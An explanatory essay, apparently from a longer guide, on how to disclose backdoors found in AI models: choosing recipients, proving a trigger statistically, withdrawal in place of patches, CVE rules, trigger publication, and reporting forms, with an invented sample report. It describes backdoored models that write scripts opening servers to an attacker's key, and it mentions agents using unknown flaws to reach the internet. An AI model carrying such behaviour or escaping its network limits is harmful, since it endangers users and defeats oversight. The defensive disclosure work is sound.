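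The routine worked quickly in July 2026, after OpenAI's agents found unknown flaws in Artifactory, the package server they used to reach the internet. OpenAI reported the flaws privately to the server's maker, JFrog. JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) says the company protected its cloud customers itself and told customers who run their own copies to upgrade. Security Affairs' *OpenAI AI Model Used JFrog Artifactory Zero-Day Before Hugging Face Breach* lists nine CVE numbers for the fixes. JFrog has an interest in making its response look fast, and according to it-daily's *Before the Hugging Face Breach*, neither company had confirmed which of the flaws the agents used. Still, every customer could remove the flaws by installing a new version.

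An embargo can also leak. If word of a serious flaw in a popular programming language gets out before the agreed day, the maintainers have to release their fix early, perhaps with less testing, while attackers race to use the flaw. Some site owners may take their sites offline until they have upgraded. The leak is dangerous, but site owners will soon have a fix to install.

### Who should receive the report

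Several people may have modified a model before it appears on a public hosting site. Suppose a company trains a base model, a student fine-tunes it to write legal letters, a volunteer compresses the student's version, and a law firm runs the compressed file. If the law firm finds a backdoor, each of the other three can plausibly tell it to ask someone else. In *Position: Mind the Gap*, Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues argue that responsibility is easier to pass on because AI flaws are hard to trace, both between companies and between the AI and security teams inside one company.

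The law firm can narrow down where the backdoor entered by trying the trigger on the base model, the student's version and the compressed file. The earliest version that reacts is probably the source, and its publisher is the closest thing to a vendor. Later publishers also need a warning because they are distributing the same flaw. Hu and colleagues found that a backdoor can stay hidden until fine-tuning, so a base model that does not react may still be the source.

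Coordinated disclosure also depends on the vendor wanting the flaw fixed. The publisher of a poisoned model may have planted the backdoor, and a private report would give them time to delete evidence or use the trigger while it still works. A finder who cannot rule this out should save copies of the files and contact the hosting site first. The site can preserve the upload records and pause downloads before anyone alerts the publisher. However, it may not commit to doing anything, as Fogel and colleagues found when they reported altered chat templates.

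Even when it is obvious which vendor is responsible, that vendor may have no channel for such a report. In *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025), Piao, Li and Woods examined 264 companies from the product lists of Gartner, a market research firm. They found no reporting channel at 96 of them (36%), and only 48 had policies that mentioned AI flaws. Only seven policies named data poisoning, and one of those excluded reports about it while the other six accepted them. Other vendors might accept such a report under their general terms, but a finder cannot know this in advance.

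Two vendors excluded some AI flaws because they could not patch them. One of them, OpenAI, gave this reason for keeping model safety problems out of its reward programme. The same reasoning would exclude a backdoor in the weights, even though users most need a warning when no patch is coming.

The finder may also worry about legal action. Piao and colleagues found a safe harbour, a promise not to pursue researchers who test in good faith, in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI and 18% of the others, or about one in five of all the vendors. The promise matters most to someone probing a company's hosted service. Testing a downloaded file on one's own computer is less risky, but a finder who names the publisher may still fear a defamation claim, which a safe harbour for testing may not cover. Piao and colleagues acknowledge that their sample leaves out smaller firms, and conditions are probably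 worse among the small firms and volunteers who publish many fine-tuned models.

### What counts as proof

A software maintainer can usually confirm a report by running the attack to see whether it works. A backdoor in an AI model may work only some of the time, so the evidence for it is a difference between two rates.

Suppose a candidate trigger produces 12 bad answers in 200 requests, and an equally odd string produces 3. If the two strings had the same effect, chance would produce a gap this large in the candidate's favour about once in 60 attempts. This is fairly good evidence if the researcher tried only that string. But if her scanner suggested 50 strings and she reports only the best, there is a better than even chance that at least one would do this well even if all 50 were harmless. She should test the chosen string again on fresh requests and state how many candidates she tried.

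The recipient also needs to recreate the conditions in which the problem appeared. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need the model's version and the route by which the user reached it, such as a website or another company's product. Most of the reporting forms the researchers examined collected only the model's name or left the other details to free text. A hash identifies the version of a downloaded file, and anyone who has the file can repeat the test years later. The vendor of a hosted model can change it between the finding and the check, so failure to reproduce the finding is only weak evidence against it.

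Bieringer and colleagues warn that proving exactly what made a model misbehave may be impossible, since the cause could be data, reused weights or code. Reporters can still state firmly what a file does while leaving the cause open.

### What can replace the patch

No single measure does what a patch does for software, so a response usually combines several.

| Measure | What it achieves | What it leaves |
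|---|---|---|
| Withdrawing the file | Stops new downloads from that site | Copies already downloaded, and models built from them |
| Retraining without the poison | Gives users a clean successor | The old file, for anyone who does not switch |
| Blocking the trigger in incoming messages | Protects a deployer within hours | Variants of the trigger |
| Removing the system's access to passwords, payments or the internet | Limits the damage from any trigger | A less useful product |
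| Warning publishers of derived models | Lets them test and withdraw their versions | Versions whose publishers did not record the base model |

Withdrawing the compromised model is usually the quickest response. The hosting site should replace the download with a notice giving the file's hash, so that people who already have a copy can check whether it is affected. It should also keep a sealed copy for investigators. Retraining takes longer and helps only if the developer knows which data to leave out. Derived models need to be tested individually, because fine-tuning may have weakened the backdoor in one and left it intact in another.

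For software, an embargo gives the maintainer time to write a fix. If nobody is writing one, an embargo can still give the hosting site time to withdraw the file, large deployers time to switch models, and investigators time to save logs and check whether anyone has used the trigger. These tasks should take days or weeks, so a 90-day embargo would leave ordinary users exposed to an attacker who already knows the trigger for weeks after they were done.

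In the CVE policy for its own software, OpenAI (2025) asks researchers to stay silent until a solution or sufficient mitigation is in place, and only then sets a timeline for disclosure. If a vendor applied this policy to a backdoor that nobody can remove, and did not count withdrawing the system as a mitigation, the embargo might never end. The finder and the recipients of the report can avoid this by agreeing on a list of tasks and a final date for disclosure, and by publishing immediately if the details leak or someone uses the trigger.

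Bieringer and colleagues propose a different kind of delay, in which organisations would collect harmful inputs and share them in batches called disclosure datasets. Every provider could then prepare its next round of defences against the whole batch. This suits attacks that keep returning in new forms, such as prompts that get a model to break its safety rules, but not a backdoor in one file, because anyone running that file needs to stop immediately.

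### Whether a model can have a CVE number

A backdoored model can receive a CVE number under the current CVE Program rules. An issuing organisation may treat a product that someone has modified to make it malicious, for example by adding a backdoor, as having a vulnerability. It must not decide whether to issue a number solely because the product uses AI. It should issue one whether or not a fix exists, and lean towards issuing one if it cannot decide after a reasonable effort.

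Under other rules, a model that its owner never released should not get a number. Neither should general-purpose malicious code, which might include a model built from the start as an attack tool. The rules also exclude flaws created deliberately for research, such as the backdoors in most published experiments.

The rules are least clear about derived models. Products that share the vulnerable code must share one vulnerability number, while products that might not share it should get separate ones. This rule wasn't written for fine-tuning, which changes the weights but can keep the backdoor. If a poisoned base model had 500 fine-tuned versions, they could get one number or several hundred.

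NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that a CVE number should help users find and fix one particular weakness, whereas most attacks on models work on nearly all models. On this view, the weakness usually lies in the application that gives attackers unrestricted access to the model. In October 2025, the CVE programme's AI working group similarly told the CVE Board (2025) that most issues arise in applications of AI models, not in the models.

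NVIDIA makes one exception for deliberately poisoned weights, because a poisoned file is a distinct object that people can track, though it says provenance checks are often a better way to handle even these. In practice, poisoned models typically get no CVE number, according to a product manager at the security company Zafran (Keller, in *No CVE, no problem*). OpenAI issues CVE numbers for its own products, but its policy excludes model behaviour such as jailbreaks.

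The general objection is weak for a planted backdoor, since the flaw belongs to one file and its copies. A number would give everyone who has the file the same identifier to search for. Its record must name an affected product, describe the flaw and link to a public source, but it need not contain the trigger. A deployer could act on the record by dropping the model. Someone with a fine-tuned copy would still need the trigger, or help from someone who has it, to find out whether the backdoor survived the fine-tuning.

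### Whether to publish the trigger

If the finder of a backdoor publishes its trigger, deployers can test their own copies of the model and block the trigger in incoming messages. Outsiders can also check the accusation, which protects the model's publisher if it is innocent. But publication also lets anyone use the backdoor, when previously only the attacker and the finder could.

The danger of publishing a backdoor's trigger depends on who gains from using it. If the trigger makes an agent upload passwords to the attacker's server, a copycat gains little, because the passwords still go to the original attacker. If it makes an assistant approve any invoice, anyone who sends invoices can profit. It makes sense to publish the password trigger early and hold back the invoice trigger until the main deployers have stopped using the model. Once criminals are using a trigger, keeping it secret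 mostly withholds it from people who need it to defend themselves.

A finder can also share the trigger selectively. The hosting site could test derived models itself and tell each publisher the result without revealing the trigger. The finder could also give the trigger to large deployers that promise to keep it confidential, though every extra recipient makes a leak more likely.

If the finder publishes a hash of the trigger, deployers can hash the phrases in incoming messages and look for a match, but attackers can also use the hash to check guesses at a short trigger. If the trigger is two words from a vocabulary of 20,000, there are only 400 million possible pairs, and an ordinary computer can hash them all within minutes. The finder can prevent this by adding a long, secret random string to the trigger before hashing, but then deployers cannot use the hash to check their messages. She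 can still reveal the trigger and the string later to prove that she knew the trigger when she published the hash.

### Three proposals for handling reports

One proposal is to extend the existing system for disclosing software flaws to AI. Companies already have staff and tools that act on CVE records, and bodies such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University have long handled flaws that affect many vendors. Longpre and colleagues found that people reporting AI flaws make little use of these resources. The vendor policies also partly support the idea that existing rules can cover AI. Every policy that mentioned unauthorised access to data accepted such reports, while only three of the eleven that mentioned jailbreaks did. A finder may therefore do better to report that a model gives strangers access to servers than that it is poisoned.

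The main objection is that the CVE system was built around code with a definable defect. Fazelnia, Moshtari and Mirakhorli (2024), in *Establishing Minimum Elements for Effective Vulnerability Management in AI Software*, argue that it cannot represent flaws that come from training data or model behaviour, and call for a separate global database. The system is also under strain. A forum held by the CVE Program (2026) in July noted that AI was finding more flaws and that the resulting rise in reports was adding work at every stage from assessment to repair.

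Longpre and colleagues propose a shared reporting form. They surveyed 12 reporting systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, CERT and Hugging Face. They found that someone reporting a flaw that affected several companies had to fill in a different form for each. OpenAI's form on the Bugcrowd platform had 7 fields, and the form for MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI, had 53. Three of the 12 systems accepted anonymous reports, and eight coordinated with other organisations. Only two included a question about whether the flaw was already public, though recipients consider this critical when deciding what to handle first.

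The FLARE-AI reporting form opens with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Answering yes to the last sends the reporter to specialist authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be illegal. The answers determine which further questions appear. Six fields are compulsory, and a detailed report can have up to 30. The reporter can download the finished report or send it in one step to developers, coordinators and databases of their choice. FLARE-AI does not store reports centrally, which makes it a less attractive target for attackers.

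This would help a law firm that did not know which of three publishers to warn. But Longpre and colleagues leave supply-chain flaws, including those that spread through fine-tuning or shared training data, to future work. The form does not verify reports or require anyone to act on them, and the researchers have not yet measured whether it increases reporting or speeds up repairs.

Bieringer and colleagues want an independent body to receive reports, check them and publish what is safe. They doubt that either cybersecurity reporting or general AI incident reporting can fill this role. Of the nine AI incident collections they compared, only three took direct submissions. An independent body could hold material that neither side wants to make public, such as a company's weights or a trigger, and vouch for the result. They advise against relying on one government, noting that the manager of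 the CVE catalogue warned in April 2025 that its US funding was running out. They also reject leaving the work to insurers, and suggest regular audits to build trust.

The body would be most valuable if a finder and a vendor disagreed about a model that outsiders could not inspect. One proposed method, demonstrating the flaw on a different, public model to protect the company's secrets, would not work for backdoors. It can work for a weakness that many models share, such as a string that makes them repeat training data. But a public model will not contain the suspect file's backdoor unless someone plants it there, which would show only that the attack is possible. The body would need the suspect file itself, which it has no power to demand.

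The proposals are compatible. Anyone can test an open-weight model, so someone who finds a backdoor in one mostly needs a common name for the flaw and a way to reach everyone affected. A CVE number and a shared form could provide these. The case for an independent checker is stronger for hosted models.

### An invented report

Suppose an engineer at a hospital software company finds that Ops-8B, a model fine-tuned from the public Base-8B, sometimes writes a dangerous script. She could send this report to the hosting site:

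| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Opening questions | Known harm: none. Use by someone with bad intent: possible. Child sexual abuse material: none. |
| File | Ops-8B, version 1.2, with its full hash, download date and the settings used to run it |
| Behaviour | If a request contains a certain nine-character project code, the server set-up scripts that the model writes also give an unknown key remote access. |
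| Evidence | 171 of 200 requests with the code; 0 of 200 with another nine-character code; 0 of 200 with no code. A colleague got 168 of 200 on another machine. |
| Selection | I tried 40 candidate strings. All figures come from fresh requests made after I chose this one. |
| Related models | Base-8B: 0 of 200. A compressed copy of Ops-8B from another publisher: 166 of 200. |
| What I conclude about the behaviour | The code almost certainly causes the behaviour in this file. |
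| What I conclude about the origin | Someone likely planted it. My confidence is low, because I have not seen the training data. I make no claim about who did it. |
| Explanations ruled out | An altered chat template (the behaviour remains with Base-8B's template); a corrupted download (a second download has the same hash) |
| Explanations still open | A public document in the training data that contains both the code and the key; an undocumented remote-support feature |
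| Already public? | No |
| Requests | Hosting site: save the files and upload records, pause downloads, then contact the publisher. Publisher: search the training data for the code and the key. |
| Publication | A warning with the file's hash in 14 days, or at once if anyone uses the code. I will hold back the code itself until the main users have switched. |
| Correction | If evidence disproves a claim, I will tell every recipient within one working day, mark the claim as withdrawn, give the reason, and ask for any CVE record to be corrected or rejected. |

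The engineer makes separate claims about the behaviour and its origin because she may have to withdraw one and keep the other. Suppose the publisher searches the training data on the sixth day and finds 60 copies of an online tutorial that uses this project code and the tutorial author's own key, which the model learned to reproduce. The engineer withdraws the claim that someone likely planted the behaviour and sends the correction to the hosting site and the publisher. But the file still writes scripts that let a stranger into a hospital's server, so she keeps the warning that users should stop using it.

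After a CVE number has been issued, the issuer can correct the description. It can also reject the record if it decides that there was no vulnerability, but it must explain why. If the parties cannot agree, the issuer can mark the record as disputed and include an explanation. Some records stay disputed permanently. Members of the CVE Board have discussed whether a panel should settle such cases or whether users are better served by seeing both sides.

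The list of open explanations also makes the report easier to answer, because it gives the publisher two specific things to look for. A publisher who receives only an accusation can do little but deny it. The report does not prove that Base-8B is free of the behaviour, since a result of 0 in 200 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.5%.

### A false accusation or silence

A false accusation can do lasting damage. Users may abandon a small publisher within a day, and others may delete models they built from its work. Corrections often reach fewer people than the original claim, and each false alarm makes people more likely to ignore the next warning.

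If a model is compromised and someone who suspects it says nothing, every user stays exposed, and the harm grows with the number of downloads. Other people seldom learn about that silence, whereas they can see who made a false accusation. A finder who worries about her reputation or legal trouble will therefore tend to stay silent too often.

The choice depends on how likely the suspicion is to be right. Let p be the probability that the model is compromised, H the harm that speaking would prevent if it is, and A the harm that speaking would do if it is not. Speaking is better when pH is greater than (1 − p)A, which means when

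p > A / (A + H)

Suppose H is 100. If a false public accusation does 50 units of harm, the finder should be at least 33% sure before making one. If a mistaken private question does 1 unit, she needs to be only about 1% sure before asking it. In the earlier example of a hosting site that scans 10,000 models, a flagged model had about an 8% chance of being compromised, which is enough for a private question but far too low for a public accusation. These figures are invented. A private question also does more harm if the publisher is the attacker, which is another reason to go through the hosting site.

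The finder can also lower A by reporting what the file does without saying who is responsible. "This file, with this hash, writes scripts that open a server to an unknown key" is a claim that anyone with the file and the trigger can test, and users can protect themselves as soon as they read it. Adding "This company planted a backdoor" does not help users protect themselves, and it is the claim most likely to be wrong.
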